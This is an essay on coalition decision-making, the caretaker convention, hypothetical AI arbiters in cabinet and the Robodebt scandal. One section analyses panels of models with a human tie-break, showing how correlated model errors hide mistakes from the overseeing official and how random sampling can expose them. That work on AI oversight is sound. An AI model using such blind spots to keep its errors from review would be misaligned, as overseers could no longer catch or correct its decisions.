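German law had long required the country's last three nuclear plants to close by 31 December 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis, the coalition parties disagreed about the closures. Clean Energy Wire (2022) reported that the economy minister, Robert Habeck of the Greens, wanted to keep two southern plants in reserve until mid-April and close the third, Emsland, on time. The Free Democrats wanted all three to keep running.

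On 17 October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, wrote to the finance, economy and environment ministers. His letter began, "As Federal Chancellor, I have made the following decision," according to World Nuclear News' *Germany's Scholz decides on continued operation of reactors* (2022). He allowed all three plants to run until 15 April 2023 at the latest, which gave the Free Democrats the third plant and the Greens a firm closing date.

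Scholz cited the first paragraph of the rules of procedure, which concerns the chancellor's power to set guidelines, instead of using the casting vote. Opposition MPs remarked that he had apparently never invoked this power before. A lawyer could argue about how far the letter bound the ministers, because a closing date for three named plants is unusually specific for a "general guideline". The letter worked politically, because both partners stayed in the government and carried it out.

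The letter could not keep a reactor running unless parliament also amended the Atomic Energy Act. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Neunzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes*, put the environment and economy ministries in charge of the change. Greens ran both ministries, so they had to prepare the law that kept Emsland open, even though their party had wanted it closed on schedule.

The ministers already had a stress test, by the companies that run Germany's high-voltage grid, of how the grid would cope with an extreme winter. The Bundesregierung's *Verlängerung der Laufzeit der Kernkraftwerke* (2022), an answer to opposition MPs, cites the test to justify the extension but also says it showed that the plants could contribute only a little. The MPs thought Habeck's reserve plan ignored the test's recommendations. A better forecast might have narrowed the dispute, but ministers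 would still have had to weigh a small gain in supply against the risks of nuclear power. Scholz made that choice under his own name, and MPs then questioned his government about it.

### New Zealand: consensus and agreed disagreement

New Zealand's cabinet exists by convention and sets its own procedures. According to the *Cabinet Manual 2023*, the guide to cabinet practice from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC), ministers usually reach consensus and rarely vote. Collective responsibility then applies to their decisions.

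New Zealand's coalition of the National Party, ACT and New Zealand First took office in 2023. The Cabinet Office's *National, ACT and New Zealand First Coalition Government* (2024), a circular to ministers and senior officials, sets out what happens when the parties cannot agree. The party leaders' chiefs of staff try to settle the matter first, followed by the leaders themselves. If the leaders cannot settle it either, the parties may "agree to disagree" and argue for different positions in public and in parliament.

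New Zealand adopted this last option after it introduced proportional representation in 1996. It is available to coalition parties but not to individual ministers, according to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. Boston and Bullock, who have studied these agreements, see them as a response to a dilemma between unity and distinctiveness. The government has to work as one, but a small party that always agrees with a larger one gives voters little reason to choose it.

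Under the manual, when coalition partners agree to disagree, the cabinet or "some other agreed process" still decides the final outcome, and ministers must then carry it out whatever they said before. A bill also needs enough votes in parliament, so one that a partner refuses to back may not pass unless another party supports it.

The cabinet's agreement has less force when a statute gives a decision to one minister. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) tells ministers that the cabinet cannot make such a decision or appear to make it. Colleagues may comment, but the responsible minister may consider only legally relevant comments, and the cabinet "notes" the intended decision instead of agreeing to it. If the law let only the immigration minister cancel a visa, three party leaders could not cancel it by agreeing among themselves.

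### Governing while the parties negotiate

Under the caretaker convention, a government that has lost parliament's confidence, or is waiting for a successor after an election, keeps its legal powers but limits how it uses them. If it is unclear who will govern next, routine administration continues, and officials can usually carry out policies ministers had already settled. Ministers should postpone decisions that are significant, controversial or hard for the next government to undo. If a decision cannot wait, they should look for a temporary solution, such as extending a contract for a few months. If none exists, they should consult other parties to find out whether a majority of parliament supports the decision.

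If it is clear who will govern next, outgoing ministers start nothing new. On urgent and important matters, they follow the incoming government's advice, even if they disagree with it.

New Zealand is now in such a period. In the election of 7 November 2026, the three governing parties won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). They are negotiating with the centrist Opportunity Party, which won seven seats in its first election. No New Zealand government has needed more than three parties for a majority since 1996, and this one would need four. National could have avoided needing a fourth party by winning Hamilton East, but it lost a recount there by 189 votes.

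Reuters' *New Zealand acting PM Luxon to be acting finance minister* reports that the talks were still going on as of 6 December. Ministers who lost their seats must leave office within 28 days of ceasing to be members of parliament, so the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, will take over finance on 9 December. The 2023 coalition agreements still affect who runs which ministry while the parties negotiate a new deal, because they keep each vacant portfolio with the party that held it.

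### A tie has an outcome even without a tie-break

Albania's Constitutional Court deadlocked in February 2026 because its judges split evenly and none had a casting vote. The case concerned Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and energy minister, whom an anti-corruption court had suspended in November 2025. Prime Minister Edi Rama argued that no court could suspend a member of his cabinet before trial, and in December the Constitutional Court put the suspension on hold while it considered the case.

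The Constitutional Court of Albania, sitting with eight judges, rejected Rama's application and lifted the hold in *Decision no. 8* (2026), so Balluku's suspension took effect again. Rama accused the judges of lacking courage, and the Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) described the result as no substantive ruling. For Balluku, though, the tie had the same immediate effect as a defeat because it left the earlier decision standing.

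German law sets a similar default for administrative committees. Under section 91 of the administrative procedure law (Lexmea, *§ 91 VwVfG*), a tied motion fails if the chair has no vote. In the nuclear dispute, the default was the existing closing date. If the coalition had stayed deadlocked until the new year, all three plants would have shut, although Habeck wanted to keep two in reserve and the Free Democrats wanted to keep all three running.

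A deadlock therefore tends to favour whichever party can accept the existing position, because that party can wait. Before a coalition lets a model break ties, it should work out which party gains from the current default, since that party has little reason to agree to an arbiter.

### What changes when a model joins the argument

Suppose two parties in a coalition have £100 million to spend on floods. One wants to raise the payment for each of 200,000 flooded households from £500 to £1,000. The other wants to build flood walls that would prevent about £8 million of damage a year.

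A model could draft the options. New Zealand's existing rules would work fairly well for this, because the minister who submits a cabinet paper is responsible for it and should know it thoroughly, whoever wrote it. The model could also cost a compromise, such as a £750 payment and a shorter wall, while the party leaders were still in the room, whereas officials might need days. The main danger is that the model omits a good compromise and nobody notices, so each party should be able to add options before the comparison starts.

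A recommendation would put more pressure on ministers. If the model counts benefits over five years, the walls prevent £40 million of damage and look like poor value. Over 30 years, they prevent £240 million and look like excellent value. The walls pay for themselves after 12.5 years, ignoring interest and inflation, so whoever chooses the period may settle the argument before the cabinet meets. A coalition has one advantage over a single-party government here, because the party that stands to lose has a strong reason to find out which period the model used.

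A recommendation could also make it easier for a leader to give way. A leader who accepts the walls can tell disappointed members that an adviser chosen by both parties recommended building them, much as Habeck could point to Scholz's letter. But somebody would still have to answer for the decision, as Scholz did for his letter.

Naming a model as arbiter in the coalition agreement would go much further. No coalition is known to have done this, and under New Zealand's 2024 circular, disputes go only to people. The UAE's AI cabinet adviser makes recommendations, but that government has no coalition partners to reconcile. Any account of how the existing rules would apply to an AI arbiter is therefore inference.

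In Germany, the model could not legally settle the dispute. Under Article 65, the federal government does that, meaning the chancellor and the ministers. Even the senior officials who stand in for absent ministers at cabinet meetings cannot vote, so a model presumably could not either. The parties could promise to vote for whatever the model recommended, as the 2021 coalition promised not to outvote a partner. A minister who broke the promise would cause a political crisis, but the minister's vote would still count. The chancellor would also keep the power to set policy guidelines, which Scholz used despite that coalition's agreement.

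New Zealand's rules leave more room for an AI arbiter, since its cabinet controls its own procedures. The drafters of the manual's phrase "some other agreed process" almost certainly had a human process in mind, perhaps a vote in parliament, but read literally it could cover a model that settles an issue on which the parties have agreed to disagree. The model still could not make decisions that a statute gives to a particular minister, because the cabinet itself cannot make them. A minister who followed the model's answer without considering the case would invite the "rubber stamp" objection in court.

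A model also could not decide which parties govern. DPMC describes forming a government as a political process and insists that politicians must make the decision. The four parties now negotiating in Wellington could still use models to compare their manifestos and suggest trades, which could be very useful when each pair of parties disagrees about different things.

The best argument for using a model as an arbiter is that the parties could agree on it before they know what they will quarrel about. A rule that seems fair to both sides in advance may produce better and faster results than a threat to leave the government. But each party could later blame the model for an unpopular choice. Știrile ProTV reported that a deputy prime minister in Romania, whose coalition has also struggled to make decisions, told a television interviewer that the prime minister formally has the last word because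 somebody has to take responsibility when opinions differ. A model also cannot resign the way the Dutch cabinet resigned together over the childcare benefits scandal.

### Who writes the instructions?

If the prime minister's office ran the model, the largest party would control its settings. A junior partner would then have good reason to distrust the results, even if the settings were fair. In New Zealand, the chiefs of staff already manage consultation between the coalition parties, so they could jointly approve the model, its sources and its instructions. The coalition agreement could require all the chiefs of staff to consent to any change.

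Politics would still shape the instructions. A party with many supporters in river towns knows in advance that a 30-year comparison will usually help it and would push for one during the coalition talks, so the parties would have part of the flood argument early. That may still be an improvement, since they would have to discuss the comparison period openly and could apply it to all large projects.

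An agreement meant to last a whole term also needs a rule for upgrades. Developers replace models every few months, and a new version might recommend payments where the old one recommended walls. The parties could keep the old version, which would become outdated, or test each new one on past disputes before accepting it. They would also need to say what happens if the supplier withdraws the model or the model gives no clear answer. Without such a rule, the dispute returns to the chiefs of staff, and if they fail to settle it, the existing position stands.

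Coalition partners could probably bring rival models too. DPMC already lets a cabinet paper present conflicting advice from different agencies, and there is no obvious reason to treat advice from models differently. If one party's model recommended payments and the other's recommended walls, ministers could compare the models' assumptions and soon find that one used five years and the other 30. This would be more useful than counting the models on each side. But if the agreement made one model the arbiter, the outputs of rival models would only be arguments, and the parties would have to decide whether those outputs could be given to the arbiter.

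### Cabinet secrecy and public dissent

In New Zealand, cabinet material is confidential until the government releases it. A model's advice in a cabinet paper should fall under the same rule, although the rule was not written with models in mind. A coalition party could not safely paste such a paper into a public chatbot for a second opinion. Most cabinet papers go through a secure system open only to authorised users, so any other model the party consulted would have to run somewhere equally secure.

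Ministers and officials should not record what individual ministers say in cabinet, and official minutes contain only the decisions. A model that listened to the meeting and made a full transcript would break that rule, even if nobody outside ever saw the transcript. Ministers who expected a transcript might also stop admitting doubts or offering concessions. A model could work from the papers alone. Alternatively, the cabinet could change its rule and delete the recording afterwards, but ministers would have to trust whoever controlled the deletion.

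Private negotiations create a similar risk. Suppose each party tells a shared model the lowest payment it would accept, so that the model can look for a deal. If staff in the prime minister's office can read the logs, they can find out the junior partner's minimum. The parties would need an administrator they all trust, or separate models that exchange only formal offers.

A minister's freedom to criticise the model in public depends mainly on whether the cabinet followed its advice, because collective responsibility covers the cabinet's decision but not the advice behind it. If the cabinet chose the walls on the model's recommendation, a minister could hardly call the recommendation nonsense in public, since this would amount to attacking the decision. If the cabinet rejected the recommendation, a minister who preferred it would also have to keep quiet.

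An agreement to disagree would let the parties argue publicly about the walls but not quote from the papers, because the Cabinet Office says ministers should not use confidential information in such disagreements. The party that wanted higher payments could say that families need money now, but could not tell the public about the assumption behind the disagreement, the model's use of a 30-year period. A coalition that names an arbiter should therefore agree to publish the arbiter's instructions, and preferably its reasons, once the decision is out.

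### Can automated decisions continue under a caretaker government?

Most of these programs can probably keep running after an election. A program that was already paying £500 to every eligible flooded household would be carrying out settled policy, as an official would. Stopping it on election night would hurt families without giving the next government any more freedom.

A security fix to the program would be routine, but a new model that refused twice as many hardship claims would look like a change of policy, even if the department called it an upgrade. Officials would have to ask whether the new model could wait. A supplier's contract that ran out during the talks would be easier to handle, because the manual gives rolling over a contract for a short period as an example of a temporary solution.

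Individual decisions can also become sensitive. DPMC warns that the convention has no hard and fast rules and needs careful judgement at every level of government. An official who sees a claim that would commit the state for ten years can stop and ask the minister, but a program set up before the election will approve it unless someone has configured it to hold such claims. Departments could list these exceptions well before polling day, perhaps including long contracts, very large payments and cases the parties dispute.

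During the talks, on 9 December, Luxon takes over a ministry whose officials, and possibly programs, have been acting under someone else. On an ordinary reading of ministerial responsibility, he would answer to parliament for what they did from then on. To do that properly, he would need officials to tell him which decisions were automated and what the programs could do without approval.

An arbiter would be of little use for major decisions in this period. The caretaker convention may require a majority of parliament to support them, and the three parties that signed the 2023 agreement are one seat short of a majority. Even if the agreement had included an arbiter, it could have settled disputes only between those three parties.

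New Zealand has no general law on automated decisions to fill these gaps. In April 2026 the Law Commission (2026), which advises the government on law reform, announced that the justice minister had asked it to review the subject, with work expected to start around the middle of the year. The commission's president, Mark Hickford, said that agencies were handling the legal risks separately, which led to inconsistency, poor practice and sometimes needless caution. The review covers technology that assists decisions as well as technology that makes them, so it could deal with models that only draft or recommend. The announcement does not mention caretaker periods, but a common framework would be a good place for a rule on who may change an automated system while nobody has a majority.

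## A panel of models with a human casting vote: what the human never sees

At Sensay Island, a private project in the Philippines, 17 AI agents are supposed to vote on policy, and people can overrule them only in extreme cases. A government could use a more cautious version, in which several models decide cases and a minister steps in when they disagree. This would save a lot of work, but the minister would never see the cases in which the models agree on a wrong answer. Language models make the same mistakes often enough for this to matter.

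### Sensay Island's council of 17

Sensay, a British company that makes chatbots imitating real people, announced the project in mid-2025 (Palamountain, 2025, *Sensay Island is world's first AI-governed nation*). Each agent imitates a historical figure. Marcus Aurelius is president, Winston Churchill is prime minister and Florence Nightingale runs health, according to Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* (2025). Online residents would submit proposals for the agents to debate and vote on. VICE's *Who Needs a Human Government When You Have 17 AI Chatbots?* quotes the project's website, which instead describes a "consensus protocol" that combines the agents' views into a decision, so it is unclear how much depends on counting votes.

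Very little of this exists. McBride's *He declared a new country governed by AI* reports that a year after the launch, the island's only inhabitant was a groundskeeper. About 12,000 people had registered interest in residency, but the programme will not start until 2027. The founder, Dan Thomson, says he has a lease and development rights, but he did not answer a request to confirm the documents. Sözcü's *12 bin kişi şimdiden sakini olmak istiyor* notes that digital residency does not give anyone the right to live in the Philippines. The agents work as chatbots and have debated an AI-drafted charter, but press accounts describe no policy that they have put into effect.

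Although the nation is billed as AI-governed, residents could nominate replacements for the agents, and people would have to carry out the council's decisions. Thomson told McBride that it is hard to find someone impartial who will do this "to the letter". He expects the job to shrink once the agents have bank cards and can hire contractors. The charter also creates a "Human Override Assembly" of nine elected residents, who could stop decisions that pose existential risks or "fundamentally contradict human values". That bar is so high that the assembly would have no grounds to step in if the council misread a map and refused someone permission to build a house.

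Alondra Nelson, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called the project's founding principles "deeply anti-democratic" because they come from one company and one founder. Thomson replied that residents can vote to replace any member of the cabinet. Nelson's criticism seems right for now, since the residents who could vote have not yet been admitted.

Seventeen agents cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if they all vote, although they could split 6–6–5 over three options. But having an odd number of agents doesn't correct mistakes the agents share. If all 17 characters run on the same model, their personalities may affect their tone more than their judgment. The real Churchill despised Gandhi, but when McBride asked the AI Churchill about Gandhi, it said the two were "united by principles larger than our historical disagreements".

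### Two models and a minister

Suppose two models each decide whether a flooded family qualifies for a hardship payment. The department acts on their answer if they agree, and the minister, or an official acting in the minister's name, decides if they don't. The minister can break a tie but cannot overturn an answer the models agree on. A German chancellor with a casting vote is in a better position, because the chancellor is there for the rest of the meeting and also hears what the ministers agree on.

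Researchers already use a similar design to check data. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined only the items on which two models and an existing label did not all agree. If the two people disagreed, the answer was decided by a majority of five votes, two of them from the models. A department that copied this last step would let the models help decide cases they had failed to settle.

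The arithmetic for the flood claims needs three numbers. Each model errs at rate *e*, both err on the same claim at rate *c*, and the human errs on disputed claims at rate *h*. The first model is wrong alone on *e* − *c* of the claims, and so is the second, so they disagree at rate 2(*e* − *c*). If both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, and the claim never reaches the human. The final error rate is therefore:

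*c* + 2(*e* − *c*)*h*

In an example with 10,000 claims, *e* is 5% and *h* is 20%. If the models' errors are independent, meaning that one model is no more likely to be wrong on a claim when the other is, *c* is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If half of each model's errors are shared, *c* is 2.5%.

| Out of 10,000 claims | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that reach the minister | 950 | 500 |
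| Wrong answers that never reach the minister | 25 | 250 |
| Disputed claims that the minister gets wrong | 190 | 100 |
| Total wrong decisions | 215 | 350 |

More training or time for the minister could reduce only the 100 errors on disputed claims. Even a perfect human would leave the 250.

Shared mistakes also make the system look better than it is. The minister's workload falls from 950 claims to 500, which a department could easily take as a sign that the models are improving. The number of disputes alone cannot show whether they are, because two models that each err on 257 claims and share seven of those errors produce 500 disputes, and so do two models that each err on 500 and share 250.

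There is still a good case for the design. Either model alone would get 500 claims wrong, so adding the second model and the minister reduces errors in both scenarios. The design also makes good use of officials' limited time. Exactly one model is wrong in every disputed claim, while only about one agreed claim in 38 is wrong even when the models share many mistakes. If officials have 500 hours, they can spend an hour on each of the 500 disputed claims or three minutes on each of the 10,000. Conflicting answers probably also discourage automation bias, since the official cannot simply accept the machine's recommendation.

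The benefit depends on how well officials decide disputed claims, which are likely to be harder than average. If they did no better than a coin toss, the final error rate would be 5%, the same as for one model alone, however many mistakes the models shared. Officials also have to be available to decide these claims. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which tests a system that acts when models agree and otherwise refers the case to a person, warns that without staff for the review queue "the gate becomes a silent drop". A six-month wait for a decision on a disputed claim is close to a refusal for a family without a kitchen.

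### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

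These percentages are not estimates of *c*. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same wrong answer, so the relevant figure is how often both are wrong on the same case. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a closer measure, CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, but a simple version works for the flood claims. With 250 shared mistakes, the two models agree on 95% of claims, while independent models would agree on 90.5%. The excess is 4.5 points out of a possible 9.5, which gives a score of 0.47 on a scale from zero for independent models to one for models with identical answers.

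Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and does not establish why this happens.

Much newer models also tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two models have equal error rates, this correlation equals the simple version of the CAPA score. The assumption that the flood models share half of their errors, with a score of 0.47, is therefore not especially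 pessimistic. A correlation of 0.56 would raise the number of hidden mistakes from 250 to about 290.

Choosing the better of two responses is a different task from assessing hardship, and some of the shared "errors" may be faults in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong on the same questions. Such faults do occur: *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the questions nearly all the models failed had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)".

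The Colombian study also suggests where shared mistakes come from. Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, without internet access. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models did not have, or on a court ruling too recent for their training data. Both problems could easily arise in a government department. If a clerk forgets to scan a page of the family's file, no model on the panel will see that page, whoever built the model.

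### Would more models, or more varied ones, help?

A majority vote of the 15 models in the Colombian test got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This is partly because the panel included some weak models, so the test doesn't fairly measure a panel of equally strong ones. But on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, so on about 14% of them the vote failed to pick a correct answer that some model had given.

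*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It estimates how many independent voters a panel is worth by dividing the number of models, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. At the same correlation, a council of 17 would be worth about 2.3, so Sensay Island would gain almost nothing from the last eight members.

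A department could require unanimity instead of a majority. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. A department with these results would have sent 681 cases to people and still made about 29 mistakes that nobody reviewed. Its own results might well be better, because Kohli used older models and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But each additional model that has to agree sends more cases to people, and it removes fewer hidden mistakes if it makes the same errors as the others.

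Buying models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that errors were more similar between a Google model and a large Alibaba model than between two Alibaba models of different sizes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a separate class of AI built to make decisions. A department would have to measure the overlap in errors on its own cases.

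A much weaker second model may make different mistakes, but it will also make more of them. In Hossain and colleagues' study, small open models were about 66% accurate, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. If the flood department paired its 5%-error model with one like that, the two would disagree on about 3,400 claims, nearly seven times as many as before. They would still share about 240 mistakes, because the weaker model makes so many errors that many coincide with the stronger model's by chance. The best partner is therefore about as accurate as the first model but wrong on different claims. Such a partner may be hard to find if capable models keep becoming more alike.

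The simplest panel is one model asked the same question many times. Ding (2026) examined this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 50 answers to each question. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, but it did so for every model and test, which supports using disagreement to decide which answers people should check. On graduate-level questions where at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard, so the figure is a poor guide to error rates in a benefits office today, but it does show that a model can be consistently wrong.

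### Finding the mistakes that nobody disputes

Many schemes already let citizens appeal, which can correct some of the 250 hidden mistakes. But a family that receives money by mistake will not appeal. If half of the mistakes were wrongful refusals, and one in five of those families appealed, appeals would reveal 25 of the 250. If the refusal letter mentioned that two AI systems had reached the same conclusion, even fewer families might appeal. Appeals should go to a person, because a third model would probably repeat many of the mistakes.

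The department could also require a person to decide certain claims, even when the models agree. The law may require this unless a statute lets computers decide, because the minister's casting vote on the 500 disputed claims gives no authority for the 9,500 automated decisions. Responsibility would also be unclear, because a minister who had promised to settle disputes between models could truthfully say that a claim the models agreed on never reached them.

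Where the law allows either approach, reserving claims for people helps only if people decide them more accurately than the models. Suppose officials take over 1,000 claims on which the models agreed, including 100 that the models got wrong. If the officials err on 5% of these claims, they correct 95 mistakes and add 45, leaving 50 wrong decisions. If they err on 20%, they correct 80 and add 180, leaving 200. Good claims to reserve are therefore those where a person can find out something the models cannot, for example because a document is missing or a rule changed last month.

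Both methods miss mistakes that nobody expects. Random checks can find these, because every agreed claim has the same chance of selection. With 250 mistakes among 9,500 agreed claims, a sample of 500 would contain about 13. If the models' errors were independent, it would contain one or two. The sample therefore gives a rough estimate of the total mistakes among agreed claims, which the number of disputes cannot. Finding 13 would be consistent with a total of about 150 to 420. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes.

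The checks have to be more careful than ordinary reviews. If officials wrongly objected to just 3% of the correct decisions in the sample, they would raise about 15 false alarms, more than the number of real mistakes. A second official should look at each objection. To limit automation bias, the first official should decide the claim from the original file before seeing the models' answer. The checks would double the number of files that officials read, from 500 to 1,000, which is still a tenth of the total.

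Correcting the 13 claims would leave about 237 other mistakes in place, so the department would need to look for a common cause. If seven of the 13 families had an insurer that paid late, officials could find and reopen the other agreed claims with late insurance payments. They could then send all such claims to a person until someone fixed the problem. The two models might share different mistakes after either was upgraded, so the department would have to draw a fresh sample each time.

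## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: who answered

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and told hundreds of thousands of people they owed the government money, often wrongly. Checking a random sample of files by hand would probably have exposed the fault within weeks. In the Netherlands, the tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or made them repay childcare benefit they had largely been entitled to.

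Robodebt averaged people's incomes using simple arithmetic. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model alongside harsh rules and decisions by its own staff. No Australian minister lost office over Robodebt, while the whole Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021. Its prime minister formed another cabinet a year later.

### How averaging produced debts

Australian benefits for people on low incomes depend on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave their income for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, got from one to the other:

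1. It took a person's income for the year from the tax data.
2. It divided that income equally among the 26 fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that their report was right.
5. If the person did not do so, it demanded repayment.

Suppose Sam earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total. He then loses his job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he earned nothing. The program averages his income over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when he had no job. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight, the department seems to have overpaid him by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. The department asks him to repay A$5,850, although he owes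 nothing.

Officials had long used averaging as a last resort, after a compliance officer had looked for better evidence from the claimant and others, such as employers. Robodebt removed the officer's search, so Sam had to find the evidence himself. The department went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, and few people keep payslips from a casual job for that long.

Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies, and almost nobody on these benefits had steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who later analysed the department's data, told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017, when his reaction was "they can't possibly have done that".

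In 2021 the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$750 million of this. Some press reports, such as ThePrint's, give A$1.76 billion as the amount collected.

### The legal warning and the cabinet paper

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Human Services went ahead with its proposal. On 12 February 2015 it asked Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, for permission to develop the idea. It told him in the request that Social Services thought the law would have to change. He agreed eight days later.

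By the time a cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March, the proposal said that no change in the law was necessary and did not mention averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had told his counterparts at Social Services that the revised plan would not use averaging, and had deleted the reference to it. The Social Services officials discovered before the committee met that the plan still depended on averaging. By then they had accepted Human Services' argument that the plan only automated a method already used as a last resort, and so needed no new law.

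Complaints reached the press in late 2016, and Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix some of the problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. He did not know that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had misled his office about the earlier legal advice. Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected debts based on averaging, but their decisions were unpublished and the department kept using the method. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

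The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023, a year after a change of government. Its findings on six ministers, as reported in The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, Goulburn Post and The New Daily (2023), varied considerably.

| Minister | Portfolio | Holmes's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Morrison | Social Services | Took the proposal to cabinet without asking obvious questions about its legality |
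| Marise Payne | Human Services | Could not reasonably have known about the legal concerns |
| Christian Porter | Social Services | Did not adequately carry out his duties as minister, and made misleading statements to the media about the scheme |
| Alan Tudge | Human Services | Used the media to discourage criticism, although he knew of the scheme's failures |
| Michael Keenan | Human Services | Did not satisfy himself that the scheme was legal |
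| Stuart Robert | Government Services | Publicly cited statistics about the debts that he knew could not be right |

Robert had told the Royal Commission that cabinet solidarity obliged him to defend the scheme whatever his private doubts. Holmes replied that nothing obliges a minister to make statements he knows are false. She was surely right, since collective responsibility requires ministers to support a decision but doesn't require them to invent evidence for it. But his answer shows how the convention can delay the discovery of harm, because the minister best placed to tell the public that the debts were unreliable believed his job was to say they were reliable.

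### Two verdicts on Morrison

Holmes referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of her report. The commission at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of people complained, the commission's inspector found the decision flawed because the head of the commission had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. Deputy commissioner Kylie Kilgour then ran the investigation and published her report in March 2026. She found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that Morrison and the other three officials had not.

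Morrison had read in February that the law would have to change, and then presented a paper in March saying that it would not. Holmes and Kilgour disagreed about whether he should have asked why.

Under the Cabinet Handbook, ministers take full responsibility for the accuracy of advice that goes to cabinet under their names. The second paper reversed the legal position without explanation, so Holmes thought that Morrison could not rely on it without asking a further question, and that by not asking he let cabinet be misled.

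Kilgour thought that an ordinary minister in Morrison's position would not have noticed a conflict. Departments often disagreed early on and settled their differences later, and ministers treated the final paper as the department heads' guarantee that those differences had been settled. Morrison's portfolio alone had 51 proposals in that budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mainly from finance department summaries. Kilgour added that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood the scheme better and that it was lawful, and he would hardly have been at fault for accepting that answer.

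Her last argument depends on what he would have asked for. Asking why Social Services had changed its mind would probably have got him the reassuring answer, but asking to see the legal advice might have produced the 2014 advice, which contradicted it. Kilgour herself concluded that competent independent advice would very likely have stopped the cabinet committee from approving the scheme without a change in the law. So the minister could have asked a useful question, though few ministers working at that pace would have thought to ask it.

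The two verdicts are also less contradictory than they look, because Kilgour was deciding whether Morrison had been corrupt. She accepted that a minister may be responsible to cabinet for a department's failings without being personally at fault. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, presented her report as a rejection of the case against him. He pointed out that officials had devised the scheme and that the plan included a pilot, and said that implementation began after he had left the portfolio. He also said that Social Services had withheld its advice that legislation was required. The final paper did omit that advice, but he had been told about it in the February request.

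### Consequences in Australia

None of the six ministers received a formal penalty. Morrison became prime minister in 2018 and was still in office when the scheme ended. He lost the 2022 election, but voters at a general election decide on much more than one benefits scheme.

Withnell and Wilson had both retired by the time of Kilgour's findings, and neither will face prosecution on the evidence she gathered. The commission can compel people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use key parts of those answers against them. Without that material, Kilgour found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. In a separate process in 2024, the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the public service's code of conduct. Officials who had already left could not be demoted or fined. The Royal Commission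 had recommended changing the law so that the commissioner could at least make a formal declaration against them.

The Greens said the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had walked away "scot-free", according to The Point (2026). That is a bit strong for officials whose names will always be linked to a finding of corruption, but it fairly describes what happened to the ministers.

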